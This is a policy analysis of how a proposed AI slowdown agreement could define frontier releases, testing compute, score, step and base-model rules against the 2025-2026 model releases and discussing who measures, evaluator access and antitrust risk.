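The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a medical device again if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a scanner better than software that its manufacturer retrains regularly. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review.

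For devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from more kinds of scanner. The company would release the new version only if it still found at least a set share of strokes. The ordinary rules would apply to any change outside the plan.

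The 2022 law also fixes the baseline for comparing devices. Many devices reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has been changed under such a plan, a company can use only the version from before those changes for the comparison. This prevents a series of planned updates from moving devices away from anything the FDA has reviewed.

This approach might work for AI models that change every month. A developer could file a plan to retrain its model on recent data, and testers could approve the method and tests in advance. But the FDA mainly checks that an updated device is no worse, while a slowdown agreement has to check that an updated model is not much better, so the plan would need a limit on capability as well as a minimum standard of safety. For example, updates could go out without further review if the model stayed within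 three index points of the last frontier release.

A stroke detector also has one intended use, so its maker can specify in advance which results matter. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and retraining it for one use may also improve it at another that nobody planned to test. An approved plan would probably work best for narrow repairs, with a broad set of tests to catch unexpected gains.

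### Where the comparison with missiles breaks down

Only a few of a missile's physical characteristics matter to the rule, and inspectors can measure most of them directly. Testers can learn little about a model's abilities from its weights without running it, and they can't try everything it might do. A missile design also eventually stops changing much, which is why SALT II could fix the measurements at the 25th launch. AI developers have no equivalent point, because they can keep improving a model after release and customers can find new ways to use it.

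The percentages don't transfer to a capability index either. A 5% increase in throw-weight means the same whether the parties count in kilograms or pounds, because both scales start at zero. Epoch AI's index has no natural zero. GPT-5 scores 150 on it, so a 5% gain would be 7.5 points. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, GPT-5 would score 50 and a 5% gain would be 2.5 points, although the models would be the same. An agreement can use a percentage for training compute, but it needs a fixed number of points for an index.

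An AI developer can keep an exact copy of an old model for testers to run again years later, whereas the Americans couldn't go back and measure the SS-13's early flights with better equipment. To make such retesting possible, the parties should require each developer to preserve every frontier release, together with the software that customers used with it.

START I's rule about light test loads is worth adapting too. A model's official score could be the best result that either the testers or the developer can get from it, including in the developer's internal tests. A developer then couldn't use a strong setup internally and report a lower score from a weaker one. This rule would be harder to enforce than the one for missiles because nobody can calculate the most a model can do the way engineers can use physics to calculate how much a rocket can lift.

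Disputes about AI would also need to be settled much faster. The argument over the SS-25 lasted from February 1983 until at least June 1986, long enough for seven 24-week intervals. But each ruling on AI would matter less. SALT II allowed one new type for the life of the treaty, so losing the argument would have meant giving up a missile. Under a minimum interval, a developer that loses would only have to wait, usually for weeks, so it may find the ruling easier to accept.

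## What each definition would have counted in 2025 and 2026

Developers were not under a slowdown agreement in 2025 and 2026, so they had no reason to time or label their releases around a definition. Those years are therefore a fair test of how often each definition would have started a waiting period.

The table lists 14 releases. The dates and scores up to August 2026 come from Epoch AI's data for its capability index. The compute figures are also Epoch AI's estimates, and it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. The other index is from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, and its scores are as of November 2026. "By" means the model was already out on that date, and a dash means no score.

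| Released | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Base model | Epoch AI index | Artificial Analysis index | Access at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Undisclosed | New | 137.6 | – | Research preview |
| 14 Apr 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 137.5 | – | API only |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | Undisclosed | Probably GPT-4o's | 147.1 | – | Public |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Undisclosed | 150.0 | – | Public |
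| 24 Apr 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | Probably new | 149.2 | – | Open weights |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 162.5 | – | Public, after the limited Mythos Preview |
| 13 Aug 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | Undisclosed | Probably unchanged | 155.2 | – | Open weights |
| By 3 Sept 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 164 or 166 | – | Public |
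| 3 Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed | Probably new | 166 | 57 | Selected organizations, then public within days |
| By 23 Oct 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 166 | – | Public |
| By 17 Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | In the top two | Above 62 | Public |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | In the top two | 62 | Paid ChatGPT plans and API |
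| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | – | 57 | Paid ChatGPT plans and API |
| By 18 Nov 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | – | Slightly above 60 | Public |

The base-model entries for GPT-4.5 and o3 are based on the pretraining losses that oaoage reproduces. The entry for GPT-6 Astra is based on the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, in which OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training" among other things. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models top Epoch AI's index.

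### How often developers release models

NelsonDP assumes that the frontier moves at a cadence of four to six weeks. Whether that is right depends on what one counts.

From the end of January 2025 to July 2026, OpenAI launched 28 of the models in Epoch AI's data, including mini and nano versions and two models with open weights. These launches took place on 16 days, or about once every five weeks. OpenAI's 11 main flagships, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, came an average of nine weeks apart, with gaps of between four and 16 weeks. Anthropic's flagships, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, came about every eight weeks.

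NelsonDP's figure also roughly fits the industry as a whole. Between March 2025 and June 2026, some developer set a new record on Epoch AI's index about every six weeks. But the proposed agreement limits how often each developer makes frontier releases, and a single developer's frontier releases are further apart.

Chinese developers' release rates vary too much for a single assumption to fit them all. NelsonDP assumes that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release models roughly monthly. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek launched a model about every 12 weeks from January 2025 to August 2026, while Alibaba launched one about every three weeks from February to August 2026. A 12-week minimum interval that counted every launch would barely affect DeepSeek, but Alibaba would have to cut its launches by three-quarters.

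### Four rules on the same releases

Suppose an agreement had taken effect at the start of 2025, when the best model on the index was OpenAI's o1, with a score of 142.7. One rule counts any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A second counts any model that scores above 145, slightly more than o1. A third, the step rule, counts any release that scores at least five points above the same developer's last frontier release, with the developer's best 2024 model as the first baseline. A fourth counts the first release built on each new base model.

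| Release | Compute above 10^26 | Score above 145 | Five-point step | New base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Unknown | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | Unknown | No | No | Unknown |
| o3 | Unknown | Yes | No, by 0.6 points | Probably not |
| GPT-5 | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | Yes | No, by 0.8 points | Probably |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
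| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | Probably not | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Unknown | Yes | No | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Unknown | Almost certainly | No | Unknown |
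| Gemini 4 Neon | Unknown | Almost certainly | Probably not | Unknown |

No release has the same known result under all four rules. GPT-6 Astra comes closest, counting under two rules and probably a third. GPT-4.5 counts only as a new base model, and o3 counts only under the fixed score, although o3 was nearly ten points more capable.

The fixed-score definition would have excluded the two weakest models and counted all the others, including GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of its family, which scored 146.3 in March 2026.

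Public information almost never shows whether a model would have counted under the compute rule. None of the 14 models in the table is known to be above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's chief architect has said that most Claude models released in 2026 were below that threshold, but not which ones. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which is not in the table, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month later and scored three points higher, with an estimated compute of about an eighth of Grok 4's. If both estimates are roughly right, the rule would have delayed Grok 4 but not GPT-5.

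For OpenAI alone, the rules imply very different gaps between frontier releases.

| Rule | OpenAI releases that count | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 145 | At least 13 launch days from April 2025 to November 2026 | About 7 weeks on average |
| Five-point step, main models only | GPT-5, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-6 Astra and perhaps GPT-6.2 Astra | 26 and 30 weeks, then perhaps 11 |
| Five-point step, including Pro versions | GPT-5, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and perhaps a later model | 18 and 19 weeks |
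| New base model | GPT-4.5, then at least one in 2026 | 49 to 79 weeks |
| Compute above 10^26 | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI sells Pro versions of many models, which use more computation on each answer. Including them changes every entry after GPT-5 under the step rule. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro count, and GPT-6 Astra would then be a minor update because it scores only a little over four points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI also launched a GPT-6 Astra Pro, which might have counted. Customers could buy the Pro versions, so leaving them out is hard to justify, but the drafters of an agreement could easily forget to mention them.

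The range for new base models is wide because it is unclear which release first benefited from the much faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that began in February 2026. It could have been GPT-5.3 Codex that month, GPT-6 Astra in September or one in between.

### What the waits would have done to OpenAI

We can apply NelsonDP's schedule, with a minimum interval that grows by two weeks per counted release up to 12, to OpenAI's actual release dates. We assume that research would have continued at the same pace, and we count models launched on the same day as one release.

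Under the fixed score, the first waiting period starts with o3 in April 2025. The rule delays no releases before the autumn, because the actual gaps between OpenAI's releases are longer than the required intervals. GPT-5.1 is then delayed by 19 days, to 2 December, and GPT-5.2 by two months, to 10 February 2026, by which time GPT-5.3 Codex is also ready. OpenAI would probably have skipped GPT-5.4, since GPT-5.5 would have been finished before the next permitted date, 5 May. GPT-6 Astra moves from 3 September to 20 October, and GPT-6.2 from 17 November to 12 January 2027.

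Under the five-point step, the same schedule would have delayed no releases. Even a flat 12-week interval from the start would at most have delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by nine days.

The parties could make the step smaller. According to Epoch AI, the frontier of its public index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so a five-point gain takes about 19 weeks. A rule that counted a release every nine weeks, as often as OpenAI launches flagships, would need a step of about 2.4 points. To match the four to six weeks that NelsonDP assumes, it would need a step of 1.1 to 1.6 points. But Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the best models of mid-2026 extend about three points either way, which implies a standard error of nearly two points, larger than the step NelsonDP's figure would require.

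A three-point step would count o3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with gaps of 34, 12, 18 and 8 weeks between them. GPT-5, OpenAI's most heavily anticipated model of 2025, would be a minor update because it scored only 2.94 points above o3.

Near misses like this are common. o3's measured gain over o1 was 4.4 points, but if the errors are independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that its true gain was above five. On Anthropic's in-house index, the gain was 6.5 points and o3 would have counted. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 and passed the five-point test by 0.07 points. In Epoch AI's other set of scores, which comes with the compute estimates, it scored 154.7 and fails the test.

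### GPT-4.1 and the missing safety report

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the usual safety report, called a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) reports that a spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, said there would be no separate card because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". Researchers accused the company of lowering its transparency standards.

OpenAI repeated its position in May, when it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports that the company acknowledged GPT-4.1 was better and faster than GPT-4o, but argued that it offered no new modalities (types of input or output, such as images or sound) or ways of interacting with the model.

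The dispute was over a voluntary practice, since California had not yet passed SB 53. Both sides had a reasonable case, because they were comparing GPT-4.1 with different models. GPT-4.1 scored five points below o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, and almost ten points below o3, which came out two days later. Compared with those models, it was far behind the frontier. But it scored eight points above the latest GPT-4o, the model it improved on. In OpenAI's own comparison, paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time.

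The Frontier Model Forum's 12-month definition would have counted both GPT-4.1 and the tiny GPT-4.1 nano as frontier releases by OpenAI, a member of the forum. In April 2025, the best model that had been out for a year was GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 127.6. GPT-4.1 scored ten points higher, and GPT-4.1 nano scored three points higher.

For a slowdown agreement, OpenAI's answer that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model looks right. Customers could already buy something more capable, so GPT-4.1 did little to advance the frontier. The answer is less convincing as a reason not to publish a safety report, because a model can have weak safeguards without being the best available. VentureBeat reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, which tests how well a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards, behind both o3 and the small GPT-4o mini. It scored much better, at 0.96, on prompts that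 people had written. If a slowdown agreement and disclosure rules used the same definition of "frontier", that definition would give the wrong result for one of them.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview, so a strict reading of "public deployment" might exclude it, even though it was the only OpenAI release of 2025 that clearly had a new base model.

### GPT-6 Astra before and after an index changed

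OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Yet OpenAI's launch announcement gave the model a score of 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 60.9 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored lower than three Claude models, one of them nearly three months old.

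Six days later, GPT-6 Astra was tied for first place with a score of 53, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company had revised its index, but the models had not changed. The changes to the index included a harder version of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and a new test of business automation with private questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on the new Terminal-Bench, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40%.

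Under a five-point rule based on this index, GPT-6 Astra would have been a minor update on 3 September and a frontier release on 9 September. The revision was part of a planned update, and the harder tests probably measure the difference between the two models better. Freezing the index is the obvious way to stop rulings from changing, but it would have kept the older version, under which Astra was a minor update.

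Epoch AI's scores lead to an answer between the two. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The four-point gain is too small to count by itself, but GPT-5.6 Sol had not counted either, so the small gains added up and GPT-6 Astra passes the step test. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

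Fable 5.1 shows how a fixed score can fail in the same way. Lee gives it 164, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it level with Gemini 4 Argon at 166, so whether it reached a threshold of 165 would depend on which figure was used. Epoch AI has also replaced the statistical method behind the index with a Bayesian one, which Barry, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Such changes are good for research, but a developer would certainly contest one made during its 24-week wait.

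A test based on dangerous abilities would clearly have counted GPT-6 Astra as a frontier release. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes. It turned 39% of a set of software flaws from the previous three months into working attacks, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A general index can easily hide this increase by averaging it with scores on legal and spreadsheet tasks.

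### GPT-6.2 Sol: the same ability for less money

OpenAI released two models to the same customers on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra "our new frontier model" and describes Sol as an efficient model for everyday work.

Sol's measured ability is at the level that OpenAI had called a generational leap eleven weeks earlier. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Sol 57 points, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Sol beats GPT-6 Astra on a test called LifeVal at about a seventh of the cost.

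A step rule would treat Sol as a minor update because it does not improve on the best model OpenAI already sold. The argument for counting it is that a customer can now run six to seven times as many tasks for the same money. For some purposes, such as searching a large body of software for flaws, the number of tasks run matters as much as how well each is done, and more people can now afford to run them. If the parties want time for society to adjust to what AI does in practice, a sudden fall in price may matter more than a gain of a few points in the top score.

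But the comparison with GPT-6 Astra exaggerates how sudden the fall was. OpenAI already sold GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55, at the same price per token, so customers of the cheaper line gained only two points from GPT-6.2 Sol. The new model lost three points on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, mainly because it left out important facts when answering questions about code. A rule that compared each model with the best one previously available at a similar price would probably not count GPT-6.2 Sol either.

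That seems the right result. Testers and the public had already been using a model this capable for 11 weeks, and an agreement that made developers wait to lower their prices would lose support quickly. The parties might still ask for a short safety review, since a cheaper model is a different model and can fail in different ways.

GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to classify. It gained five points on the Artificial Analysis index, from 57 to 62, but did not improve on coding agents. Using whole-number scores, it would count if the rule required a gain of at least five points, but not if it required more than five.

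In July OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models on one day, all scoring above 155 on Epoch AI's index. Under the fixed score, NelsonDP's schedule would add two weeks to the interval if the launch counted as one release, and six if each model counted separately. Counting launch days avoids the six-week addition, but it encourages developers to hold models back and release them together.

### What version numbers leave out

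Developers' names for their models turn out to be poor evidence of how much changed.

| Change of name | Gain on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 1.0 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | About 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 5.0 |
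| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April to August | 5.9 |

The largest gain in this list came between DeepSeek's April and August versions, which had different dates but the same version number. Their 90% intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is almost certainly real. Google also put out three dated versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and June 2025, but their scores stayed within three points of one another. Exempting updates that keep the old name would have been a serious mistake in DeepSeek's case, though harmless in Google's.

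OpenAI's use of "frontier" doesn't help much either. It described GPT-5.4 as a frontier model in its release notes, although the model scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5.3 Codex had a month before.

DeepSeek's summer releases also show a gap in the step rule. Two weeks before the August version of V4 Pro, the company released a new version of its smaller V4 Flash. It scored 154.4, which was enough to count as a frontier release and reset the baseline. The larger V4 Pro then scored 155.2, less than a point higher, so it counted as a minor update. A developer could do this deliberately by releasing the small model of a new family first and the large one shortly afterwards, as long as the large one scored within the step of the small one.

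### What the missing figures prevent

Outsiders can apply the capability rules fairly well but can hardly apply the other two at all. Only three of the 14 releases have a compute figure or a closely related model that has one, and none of those figures settles a close case at the 10^26 FLOP threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated total is 3% below the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so another 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training would put it over the threshold. The August version may well have used that much more, but there is no public estimate for it.

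Base models are even harder to count. Artificial Analysis's page on GPT-6 Astra lists a knowledge cutoff of April 2026, five months before the model's release, which fits a recent pretraining run. But a developer can also teach an old base model newer facts by training it further, so the cutoff isn't proof. The pretraining losses that Kaplan and OpenAI published are better evidence, though the companies chose what to disclose and when.

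Even the capability results are uncertain for the newest models. This report has no exact Epoch AI index score for four of the releases, and reviewers disagree about some of the others. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon was a small improvement over Gemini 4 Carbon. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026), which tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and finance, describes Neon as "an impressive improvement" but still overrated.

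However, the rules would count different releases even with better data. If every developer published its compute and the history of its base models, that would fill in the "unknown" entries, but GPT-4.5 would still be a new base model with a modest score, and o3 would still be a large gain on an old one. The parties would still have to choose which kind of advance they wanted to slow.

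## Who measures, who rules on doubtful cases and who revises the thresholds

Outsiders lack most of the compute figures and training histories they would need to classify the releases of 2025 and 2026, so a slowdown agreement has to give somebody access to this information. The parties could leave classification to the developers, rely on outside trackers that publish scores, place evaluators inside the companies, or give the job to a government body.

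| Who classifies releases | Information needed | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer | Its own records and tests | Gains it would rather not find |
| Outside trackers | Access to released models, plus whatever developers publish | Training compute, base models and unannounced updates |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal scores, training records and interviews with staff | Whatever the developer withholds or they have no time to check |
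| A government body | The same records, with legal power to demand them | Technical details it doesn't know to ask about, and developers abroad |

### Developers classify their own releases

A developer already has the records and could classify its own release in a day. Letting developers classify their own releases is also the arrangement closest to current American policy. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

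On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls on their models' capabilities and alignment, a separate internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the whole process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

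The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Neither Mascellino nor Basu mentions a definition of "frontier model" or any limit on when companies may release one. A company can apply safety controls without a precise definition because including a doubtful model only requires some extra checking, whereas under a minimum interval it could delay the company by months.

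A borderline case at Anthropic illustrates the weakness of self-classification. In August the company's public risk report described the speedup from AI as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

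METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report on these risks did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it cited a survey with a problematic sample size and framing.

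A developer can honestly describe 1.97 as "below two" or "about two", but under a slowdown agreement, describing it as "below two" could spare the developer a 24-week wait.

### Outside trackers keep score in public

Developers cannot veto the scores Epoch AI publishes, and anyone with access to a model can try to reproduce its score. Epoch AI also estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research and for serving customers (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). These estimates are totals for each company, so they don't show how much compute went into a particular model.

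Trackers usually test a model after its release, which is too late to prevent an early release. Their scores can also be too imprecise to settle a close case. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score interval of 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than a five-point step.

Trackers also cannot measure unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had been steady apart from one jump at Mythos, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Trackers would therefore help little with a rule on internal use, but under a rule on public releases they could at least expose a developer whose "minor updates" kept setting records.

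### Evaluators check from inside

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. METR was already working at the company and published its findings on 5 November.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's in-house capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including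 other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check much of their reasoning. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. A slowdown agreement should give evaluators at least that right.

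Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission can't insist on finishing a check, even when the result would determine how a release is classified.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority for the job. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. During the assessment, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

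The results weaken part of this criticism, since METR went further than Anthropic's public report and openly described the redactions. The objection about authority still stands, because Anthropic granted METR its access, whereas a bank supervisor has access by law. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Classifying a release requires less secret information than explaining why a company's research has sped up. Evaluators would mainly need test results for the old and new models, the compute added since the last frontier release, and the history of the base model. When METR (2026) checked Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit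 the text before METR signed off on it. A developer shouldn't be able to edit a ruling on its own release, though this might be acceptable for a summary.

Staffing looks manageable. Placing a permanent team the size of METR's at each of the five developers that Epoch AI tracks would take 12 or 13 people, plus replacements for anyone with a conflict of interest.

### The measures Anthropic publishes

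In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures that every frontier developer could report: how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the developer divides its compute. It also set out a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams.

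Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the concern is AI moving from collaborating with researchers to leading research, for example by choosing its direction.

These figures could help show whether waiting periods slow research, though not whether a particular release is a new model. Anthropic described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, but METR's assessment did not verify how the company had divided its compute. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job on their chips, with the chip-hours, the model and the data involved, so that auditors can check the totals. They think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version,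 but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Evaluators could also use these logs to find a model's training compute.

Some of this information may be too sensitive to publish. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests sharing sensitive metrics only with governments or outside auditors. In a slowdown agreement, that could mean publishing each ruling and the measured gain, while only a small panel sees the evidence.

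### A government body decides

A government can compel a company to hand over records. Mowshowitz, for example, backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The subpoena could give lawmakers the evidence missing from METR's report. A government can also fine a developer that ignores a ruling. The European Commission already decides whether some models fall under the EU's strictest rules.

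Officials would need technical staff who could keep up with the companies, and would have to resist pressure to favour domestic developers. An American agency couldn't inspect DeepSeek, and China would be unlikely to accept its rulings. An international agreement would therefore need a joint body with the power to decide doubtful cases. The American and Soviet governments never gave that power to the commission that handled their missile disputes.

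Different people can do the measuring and the ruling. Embedded evaluators could test the models and report to a panel that governments appoint. The panel could then rule on doubtful cases without building its own testing laboratory, and evaluators would have less reason to fear losing access after an unwelcome result.

### Whether competitors may agree on release dates

A private agreement on release dates could break competition law. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever the motive. A court might look more closely at an agreement meant to improve safety, but the developers might still lose. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work.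 The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it assumed that competition itself was unreasonable.

Authorities have also pursued companies for jointly holding back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those companies held back technology that protected the public. A slowdown agreement would have a different purpose, since it would delay products to make them safer, but it would still involve competitors deciding together when customers get better products.

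Informal support from a government would not remove the antitrust risk. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their joint buying programme. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. The White House accord would therefore probably not protect its signatories if they used their regular meetings to agree on release dates.

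A law that imposed the waiting period would carry much less antitrust risk, since each developer would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its rivals. Congress could also exempt a voluntary agreement from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a government-sponsored voluntary agreement for national defence, though it is unclear whether a slowdown would qualify. In Europe, companies can defend a restrictive agreement by showing that it promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, and that the restriction is indispensable. Developers would have to argue that safer models count as progress.

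A developer can still delay its own releases, as Anthropic has done, provided it decides alone. Developers can also lobby together for a law. Telling each other when they plan to launch is riskier, because exchanging commercial plans can itself break competition law. An agreement should therefore have developers send advance notices to evaluators or officials, not to rivals.

### One doubtful release, step by step

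Suppose a developer made its last frontier release in week zero, with a score of 170, and has to wait 12 weeks before the next. An update counts as a frontier release if it raises the score by at least five points. In week three, the developer notifies the evaluators that it plans to release an update in week five.

The notice includes a hash of the weights, a list of changes, the compute used and the developer's test results. The developer measures a gain of four points and classifies the update as minor. It also gives the evaluators access to the new model and to the preserved old one.

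The evaluators have a week to challenge the classification. If they don't, the update goes out in week five. Rivals don't know about the update at this stage, so they can't challenge it to delay a competitor. In this case the gain is close to the limit, so the evaluators challenge the classification in week four and get two more weeks for testing. A shorter deadline would be hard to meet, since METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon.

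They test both models with the same setup and send the results to the panel, which rules in week six. Meanwhile, the developer could hold the update or release it provisionally.

| Ruling | During the dispute | Update goes on sale | Earliest next frontier release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update | Developer holds it | Week 6 | Week 12 |
| Minor update | Developer releases it | Week 5 | Week 12 |
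| Frontier release | Developer holds it | Week 12 | Week 24 |
| Frontier release | Developer releases it | Week 5 | Week 24, if it must make up the seven weeks it skipped |

Holding the update delays an honest developer by one week. Releasing it provisionally could put a much stronger model on sale seven weeks early, and a developer that had published the weights couldn't take them back. Holding therefore seems the better default, with the exception for urgent security fixes.

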